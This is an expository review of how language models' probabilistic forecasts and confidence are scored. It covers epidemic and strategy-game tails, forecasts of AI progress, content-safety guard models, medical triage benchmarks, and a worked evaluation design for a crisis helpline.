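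For example, suppose two versions of a model's forecast of measles cases both put the 75th percentile at 400, but one puts the 90th percentile at 2,000 and the other at 20,000. Interpolating between the percentiles gives a 24% chance of more than 500 cases in the first version and 25% in the second, so the Brier score for whether cases exceed 500 hardly changes. But if only 100 cases occur, the penalty for the 90th percentile, a tenth of the overshoot, is 190 in the first version and 1,990 in the second. The CRPS includes such penalties, which have no upper limit.

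More capable models tended to set their 90th percentile higher, in line with the growth so far, while their 10th percentile changed little. When growth stopped, their high percentiles were far above the outcome.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention slowed the spread. The models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse (−0.62), but they did better (0.61) when the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop. A possible collapse therefore did not cause the problem unless growth was accelerating.

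A separate experiment compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions. Both larger size and this training made the errors worse when growth stopped suddenly. After the training, the error grew at least tenfold on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

### Measles, influenza and other real data

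The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation. However, Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because they knew growth had stopped, and a forecaster who expects growth to continue will always look bad on such a set. The cases show that the error can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in normal use.

Their measles data avoid this problem. They used all 1,339 series from American states and seasons between 1928 and 1962 that had adequate records and at least a modest outbreak. The models received case numbers for the first 12 weeks of each season. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41).

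Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. More capable models did better at every threshold, both 16 and 20 weeks ahead. The extra loss under the CRPS must therefore have come mostly from outside this range, presumably from very high case numbers that were hardly ever reached. An evaluator who tested only ordinary thresholds would have missed it.

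In the 16-week forecasts, however, more capable models were better calibrated at the 90th percentile. Across the models, on average only 21% of outcomes fell below that percentile, when 90% should have. The typical forecast was too low, but the poor CRPS was probably due to a smaller number of enormous overestimates that outweighed these errors. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks.

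A hospital planner might prefer the more capable models despite their worse CRPS if running out of beds is much worse than having empty ones, but someone who has to pay for every extra bed might not.

The measles result also depends on which models are included. Leaving out three models from Mistral weakened the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, a value that could easily be due to chance.

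Influenza did not show the pattern. The correlation was 0.14 on recent American surveillance data and 0.22 on severe epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither was statistically significant. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the problem occurs only when growth accelerates, and they note that even the most explosive influenza epidemics overshot far less than the worst measles outbreaks. The influenza results fit this explanation but support it only weakly, especially the results on the older data, which only seven models forecast.

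In practice, people usually tell a model what its numbers mean. When Merrill and colleagues added one sentence saying that the measles figures described a communicable disease, the 20-week correlation between capability and performance weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough answers. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak changed the correlation from −0.49 to 0.39, so more capable models tended to do better.

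But naming the subject made no difference to forecasts of hyperinflation, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked about it directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize", but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

### Why the two studies disagree

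Merrill, Lee and Karger also worked on the November study, which found the opposite for quantities in the same strategy game. More capable models did better at every time horizon under a version of the CRPS, with an overall correlation of 0.59. Neither paper tests why the results differ, but their methods suggest some explanations.

The most likely explanation is the choice of quantities. In May, four of the six kinds of question were about quantities that often fell: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. Treasuries were the most volatile, falling by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. The correlation for the other three was only −0.26, which could be due to chance.

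The November study had no questions about the size of a treasury. Only 45 of its 300 questions about quantities concerned territory, population or the number of cities at a future date. Most of the others concerned running totals that can't fall, such as technologies discovered or cities captured. Most quantities also grew strongly after the game was paused, and the models' upper percentiles were usually too low. On such questions, a model that forecasts more growth will tend to score better. In May, forecasting more growth would have worsened its score whenever a treasury collapsed.

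The epidemic simulations differ in a similar way. More capable models did better in Starsim, both with and without a vaccination campaign, but worse in Merrill and colleagues' simulated epidemics. The Starsim report included the disease parameters and the population of 5,000, which implied that growth had to stop. The models in Merrill and colleagues' earlier study received only a rising list of numbers.

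The studies also differed in their models and settings. The May study included weaker models, and most of its strategy-game forecasts used each model's normal amount of reasoning, while Lee and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum. In the May study, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default and −0.42 among all 28, so less reasoning might have weakened the effect.

Differences in scoring are less likely to explain the reversal. The November study compared each forecast with 1,000 possible outcomes instead of one, which reduces noise but should not systematically favour more capable models. It also adjusted for the size of each quantity. But when Merrill and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the four quantities that often fell, more capable models still did worse (−0.49).

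Greater capability therefore doesn't consistently improve or worsen forecasts of extreme outcomes. It seems to help when growth continues or when the model has information about what limits that growth, and to hurt when the model extrapolates a trend that doesn't continue.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent overall records have given low probabilities to important advances in AI that then happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

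Alexander (2026) describes a second, more recent case in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved one, and Alexander cites the forecast as one of many that underestimated the speed of AI progress.

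Neither event would worsen the average score of a long forecasting record by much. The Brier scores for the two forecasts are 0.955 and 0.903, close to the worst possible, but in a record of 1,000 questions they would together raise the average by less than 0.002. Their log scores are 5.4 and 4.3 bits, which would together add about 0.01 bits to the average over the same record.

Other evidence also suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

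Some detailed forecasts erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July update raised that estimate to about 75%. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known public predictions. Four had failed, including a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, while the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

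### What a few surprises can show

If the forecasts of 2.3% and 5% had been correct and the events independent, the chance of both happening would have been about one in 870. This makes the forecasts look very bad, but people discuss these two cases because the events happened, which is again selection by outcome. Measuring calibration requires knowing how many other events the same forecasters gave similar probabilities, and how many of those never happened.

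Suppose forecasters correctly gave a 4% chance to each of five independent events. The chance that at least two would happen is only 1.5%, but with 50 such events it is 60%. Two events happening would therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration in the first case but no evidence of it in the second.

Forecasts about AI are also not independent, because faster progress makes many of the events more likely at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress is fast. Each of 50 events then has a 20% chance of happening if progress is fast, and can't happen otherwise. A forecast of 4% is correct for every event. Four times out of five, none will happen. The rest of the time, about ten will, and the forecasts will look far too low even though they were right. We can observe only one history of AI, so it is hard to tell this kind of bad luck from a mistaken view of how fast AI is likely to progress.

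The two forecasts also came from different groups, four years apart, so they are not one forecaster's record. Alexander thinks AI progress is an exception to forecasters' usual success, but reports that some experts do not think there is a problem.

The surprises still help compare forecasters who answered the same question. Someone who had given the Olympiad result a 20% chance would have put its probability almost nine times as high as the superforecasters did. That would be a good reason to trust that person's view of AI progress more, though one question is not conclusive. The evidence would be much stronger if the same person also did better on a list of questions chosen in advance, including some about events that never happened.

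The errors about AI progress are also the opposite of those in the simulated worlds, where models gave rare events probabilities that were too high. In each case, the selection method would produce errors in that direction. Lowering every small probability would improve the models' scores on the simulated tail questions, but it would have made the forecasts about the Olympiad and the Millennium Problems worse.

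## Language-model confidence on safety questions

Safety questions, such as whether a message contains a threat or a patient needs an ambulance, can often be answered immediately, whereas forecasters usually have to wait to learn whether they were right. Evaluators can therefore collect as many dangerous cases as they need and compare a model's confidence with the known answers. Many of their test sets contain roughly as many dangerous cases as harmless ones, which makes misses easy to count but is very different from the mix of cases in actual use.

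### Screening content for harm

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The items include offensive remarks, immoral acts, requests for harmful help, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each model had to flag each item or let it pass, and Hu took the model's confidence from the token probabilities of the two options. The main ranking covers five open models.

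| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.168 | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.195 | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.197 | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.127 | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.368 | 7.7% | 84.8% |

OLMo had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.127, but missed more than half of the harmful content. About 37% of the items it let pass were harmful, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. An ECE of 0.127 means that its average confidence was at most 13 points above its accuracy of 68%. A model can be wrong a third of the time and still have a fairly low ECE if its confidence is low enough.

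Hu also calculated the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 0.310 and 0.063. These figures show which way each model errs, but calculating them requires selecting items by their true label, which has the same drawback as scoring only the disasters that happened. A model that called everything harmful with 100% confidence, as Llama came close to doing, would have an ECE of 0 on the harmful items. It is fairer to group items by the model's verdict, which a user can see. Of the items Llama flagged, 52% were harmful, barely above the base rate of 50%.

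All the models were overconfident, and Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each probability by a single number. The best number ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Dividing by 9.0 turns a probability of 99% into 62%. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, because it never moves a probability across 50%. OLMo's ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.048 on held-out test items, but the model still missed 54% of harmful content. Calibrated probabilities would help someone choose a threshold below 50%, but Hu reports misses only for the models' own verdicts.

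Human reviewers could catch some of the errors if the model were less confident in its wrong verdicts. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items for review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma. OLMo, the best-calibrated model in the ranking, gained the least, with its error rate falling from 32% to 25%. The models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities for every model, but it was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

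The five ranked models are small and old. Hu also ran three reference models on the same items. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% of harmful items and raised false alarms on 9.7% of harmless ones, while gpt-4.1-mini missed 24.9% and raised false alarms on 5.7%. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering missed 20.8% and raised false alarms on 16.5%. The gap between misses and false alarms is smaller for these models than for OLMo or the original Llama, but they still missed about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful items.

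The question format may cause some of the lopsidedness. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on immoral acts fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

### The same models with 1% harmful content

On most platforms, far less than half of the content is harmful. Suppose 1% is, and each model's error rates stay the same. Its accuracy is then:

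accuracy = 0.99 × (1 − false-alarm rate) + 0.01 × (1 − miss rate)

The table applies this to 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Accuracy, half harmful | Accuracy, 1% harmful | Harmful messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 75 | 26,928 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.68 | 0.90 | 541 | 9,702 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.86 | 0.90 | 194 | 9,603 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.85 | 0.94 | 249 | 5,643 |
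| Never flagging | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0 |

OLMo now looks much more accurate than Gemma, although it misses seven times as much harmful content. Never flagging anything has the highest accuracy of all, just as never predicting a tornado was more accurate than Finley's forecasts.

The expected calibration error (ECE) would mislead in the same direction. If 99% of messages were harmless, the overall ECE would be almost the same as the ECE on harmless items. OLMo's would fall from 0.127 to about 0.06, and Gemma's would rise from 0.168 to about 0.26.

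The choice between OLMo and Gemma depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo is better than no filter if a miss is more than 21 times as bad, and Gemma is better than OLMo if it is more than about 37 times as bad. gpt-4.1-mini makes fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo, so it is better than OLMo however bad a miss is.

Hu gives a penalty formula that adds false alarms to misses, with a chosen weight on misses. Among the open models, OLMo has the lowest penalty when no more than 5% of content is harmful. However, Hu applies the formula only to models, and a comparison for rare events should always include the option of doing nothing. At 1% harmful content, with misses ten times as bad as false alarms, OLMo's penalty is 0.151 per message, compared with 0.100 for never flagging anything.

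The error rates may well not carry over to a real platform. Some benchmark items are harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous, so false alarms could be less common on everyday messages. Real harmful messages might also be easier or harder to spot than those in the benchmarks. OLMo's miss rate ranged from 16% to 94% across the seven benchmarks, so the kind of harmful content matters as much as the amount.

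### Dedicated guard models

Many companies screen messages with guard models, which developers train for that purpose. Hu tested four of them on the same items, leaving out the immoral acts. The guard models had false-alarm rates of 4% to 19%, well below the general-purpose models' average of 33%, and were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were outside its intended scope.

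*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three more guards on 13 datasets, with similar results. Qwen3Guard missed 46% of the harmful inputs, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 49% and Granite Guardian 59%, with false-alarm rates of 6% to 10%. These averages weight every dataset equally.

Faulkner and colleagues then trained other models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right, each time holding back one dataset for testing. On unfamiliar data, the predictions often still separated right verdicts from wrong ones, but their calibration got worse. Igoe and colleagues found the reverse for biological hypotheses, and suggested that calibration carried over because the base rate stayed the same. The contrast supports that explanation, since the safety datasets range from entirely harmless to entirely harmful. Faulkner and colleagues could hold the error rate to 15% by keeping only the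 verdicts most likely to be right, but someone else would then have to make the remaining 48% to 62%.

The guard that ranks content best may not have the most reliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard and compares it with existing guards. It measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of harmful items caught. Qwen3Guard had the best average (0.941, against 0.927 for LLaDA-Guard) but a higher expected calibration error (ECE) (0.138 against 0.088). The paper also reports how often each guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence, because the ECE is an average and can hide such errors. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of them.

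LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable a text would be if it were harmful and how probable if it were safe. It converts the ratio into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are harmful. If only 1% are, the odds have to be divided by 99:

odds with 1% harmful = odds with half harmful × 1/99

A probability of 99% then becomes 50%, and 90% becomes 8%. The same adjustment applies to any guard calibrated on a balanced benchmark, provided that the harmful and harmless content it sees is otherwise similar to the benchmark's.

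### Medical triage

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested models that give probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The models assessed 300 invented patient notes, a third of which described emergencies that required resuscitation. When asked whether each patient needed immediate care, a small model called Laya answered "no" for 85% of the patients and missed two thirds of the emergencies, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.025.

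The larger models caught every emergency, but their ECEs ranged from 0.149 to 0.333, so choosing the model with the lowest ECE would have meant choosing the one that missed the most emergencies. The larger models looked badly calibrated mainly because they also answered "yes" for most patients in the middle group, whose cases were urgent but not life-threatening. When Delaunay reworded the question to ask about resuscitation and exclude merely urgent cases, these models' accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points and their calibration improved greatly, so an ambiguous question can look like a fault in the model.

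In another study, the model with the best Brier score rarely identified cases that needed more information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 decisions from 62 cases. The options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent care, or asking for more information first. Jev had the best Brier score, 0.610, compared with 0.750 for giving all four options equal probability. But it chose this last option in only three of the 37 cases that required it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in ten, with a slightly worse Brier score of 0.632. A base-rate forecaster, which used only how common each action was in other cases, had an ECE of 0.009, compared with 0.226 for Jev.

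You and colleagues then asked Jev separately whether it had enough information. Jev now flagged 36 of the 37 cases that needed more information, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 that didn't. Its Brier score on this question was 0.212, no better than the base-rate forecaster's 0.199. The forecasts were still useful for ranking cases. You and colleagues chose a threshold that kept the false-alarm rate below 10% on a separate set of cases. At that threshold, Jev caught 26 of the 37 test cases that needed more information and raised 15 false alarms among the other 98, a rate of 15%. A threshold chosen on one set of cases may therefore not work as planned on another.

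Averages over all patients can also look better than the results for the sickest. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three recent models on questions about breathing problems. The table shows how often they recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

| | All 150 responses | 50 high-risk responses |
|---|---|---|
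| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

More than half of each model's errors of this kind were in the high-risk third, but the counts are small even there. ChatGPT-5.5 made four such errors in 50 responses, a rate of 8% with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, was tested on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it performed well on the cases in between. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use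 the product.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models using the records of 39,375 people who came to a hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. The two best models agreed with the physicians' urgency ratings in 61.7% of cases. The sample has realistic base rates because it is a natural mix of patients, but the overall agreement rate doesn't measure how well the models did on the most urgent ones.

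### Confidence in high-stakes answers

When a model answers difficult questions in medicine, law or finance, users need to know which answers to check. The benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, described earlier, compared ways to estimate this from the model's written reasoning or internal signals. The table compares four of these methods and includes the share of wrong answers that each identified as wrong.

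| Method | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.279 | 0.603 | 14% |
| Classifier that reads the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 | 29% |
| Same classifier, with the steps marked | 0.148 | 0.670 | 28% |
| Changes in confidence between steps | 0.174 | 0.651 | 52% |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between calibration and discrimination. But the method with the best ECE was only 0.002 short of the best AUROC, so the evidence for a trade-off among the top methods is weak. The last column shows a larger difference, with the best-calibrated method missing 72% of the wrong answers and a method with slightly worse scores on both measures missing 48%. These shares varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain. On one set of medical exam questions, calibration curves were nearly flat for almost every method, so confident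 answers were right barely more often than doubtful ones.

Training can improve both properties at once. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on seven general tasks, including trivia and school mathematics. Further training on correct answers raised the model's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, a late stage in the training of most current models, causes overconfidence by repeatedly increasing the probability of any answer that earns a slightly higher reward, until the model is nearly certain of it.

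*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. These errors can partly cancel in a mixed set, and confidence often matters most on the difficult questions.

### Estimates of cyber capability

Risk analysts also ask language models for quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that an attack on a hospital's computers would succeed. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether such estimates can be trusted. They used a related quantity with a known answer, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They gave a model descriptions of the agents and the results of all but one, and had it estimate the missing result. The model answered in the roles of five different experts, and Lorenz and Fritz averaged the answers.

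GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did well, with an ECE of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 points. A baseline that predicted the average of the other agents' results had errors of 12 to 20 points. The ECE is smaller than the average error because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out.

Each simulated expert also gave a range of plausible values, which contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn that these ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals, and the experts did not state how often their ranges should contain the true value. But an analyst who treated the ranges as upper and lower limits would have been wrong between a fifth and three fifths of the time. For safety planning, the upper limit may matter more than the average.

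On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the missing agent had outperformed all the others, so the model had to extrapolate. Anyone estimating the danger from the next, more capable AI system faces the same problem. Each benchmark provided only 20 to 30 results, too few to measure such errors precisely. None of the results concerned rare events, so a low ECE here is little evidence that a model could estimate the probability of a rare and serious attack.

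### A worked evaluation design

Suppose a helpline wants a language model to pick out messages from people in immediate danger. Its managers consider a missed message 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so they want staff to respond whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

Before anyone sees the model's answers, the managers divide the messages into groups, such as health, violence and all others, using only what is known when a message arrives. They also choose the wording of the question, the threshold of 1% and the largest acceptable miss rate, say 10%. They try different wordings and any recalibration on older messages, which they leave out of the test.

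Next, they calculate that they need about 200 dangerous messages in each stratum. If a model missed 5 out of 100, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%, which does not rule out 10%. With 10 misses out of 200, the whole interval would be below 10%, from 2.4% to 9.0%. Getting 200 dangerous messages means labelling 20,000 health messages if 1% of them are dangerous, and 100,000 messages about violence if only 0.2% are.

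To save computing costs, evaluators can run the model on all 200 dangerous health messages and a random 2,000 of the 19,800 harmless ones, counting each harmless result 9.9 times. A much smaller sample would leave the number of false alarms too uncertain. Delaunay gives an exact interval of 0% to 2.4% for no false alarms in 150 harmless cases, which would allow up to about 475 false alarms in 19,800 messages. The people who label the messages must also find the dangerous ones without the model's help, because otherwise the test could leave out the ones the model misses.

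The baseline is a base-rate forecaster that gives every health message a 1% chance of involving danger, a figure the managers take from older messages. The main score is the log score, with any forecast below 0.01% raised to 0.01%.

Now suppose they test two models on all 20,000 health messages, with these results:

| | Forecast | Messages | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2% | 17,000 | 40 |
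| | 3% | 2,700 | 80 |
| | 30% | 300 | 80 |
| Model B | 0.01% | 19,880 | 92 |
| | 90% | 120 | 108 |

The next table gives the scores, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets. The last row counts each miss as 99 false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Brier skill score | 11% (6% to 15%) | 48% (38% to 58%) |
| Log skill score | 27% (21% to 33%) | 21% (9% to 32%) |
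| Miss rate at 1% | 20% (15% to 26%) | 46% (39% to 53%) |
| False-alarm rate at 1% | 14.3% (13.9% to 14.8%) | 0.06% (0.03% to 0.11%) |
| Total loss | 6,800 | 9,120 |

Model B has a much better Brier score and is nearly always right when it raises an alarm. But it misses more than twice as many dangerous messages as model A, and its total loss is higher. Responding to every message would give a total loss of 19,800, as would responding to none. A has a slightly better log score, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a difference. The managers should calculate an interval for the difference between the two models on the same messages. If some people sent several messages, they should resample people rather than individual messages, just as You and colleagues kept all the decisions about a patient together.

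Both ECEs are tiny, even though model B's low forecasts are far too low. Model B gave 19,880 messages a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, but 0.46% of them were, 46 times as many as forecast. Its ECE is still tiny because ECE averages gaps in percentage points, and this gap is only 0.45 points.

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann et al., 2026) proposes a different calibration error for rare labels. Bins of equal width may hold hardly any positive predictions, and bins of equal size may group them all together. The paper therefore bins positive and negative predictions separately and gives each bin the same weight, which keeps the many negative predictions from outweighing the few positive ones. However, this error still measures gaps in percentage points. If each forecast value is its own bin, model A's error is 1.1 points and model B's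 is 0.2, so B again looks better. The managers would learn more from a table that puts each forecast next to the observed frequency, as the results above do.

Recalibrating model B by raising its 0.01% forecasts to 0.46% would increase its log skill score to 44%, well above model A's. But 0.46% is below the 1% threshold, so staff would still not respond to those 92 messages. The miss rate at the stated threshold therefore needs to be reported with the log score.

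The managers would have to reject both models under the rule they set at the start. Model A's miss rate is at least 15% even at the low end of its interval, above the 10% limit. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the 40 messages that A missed had the same forecast as 16,960 harmless ones.
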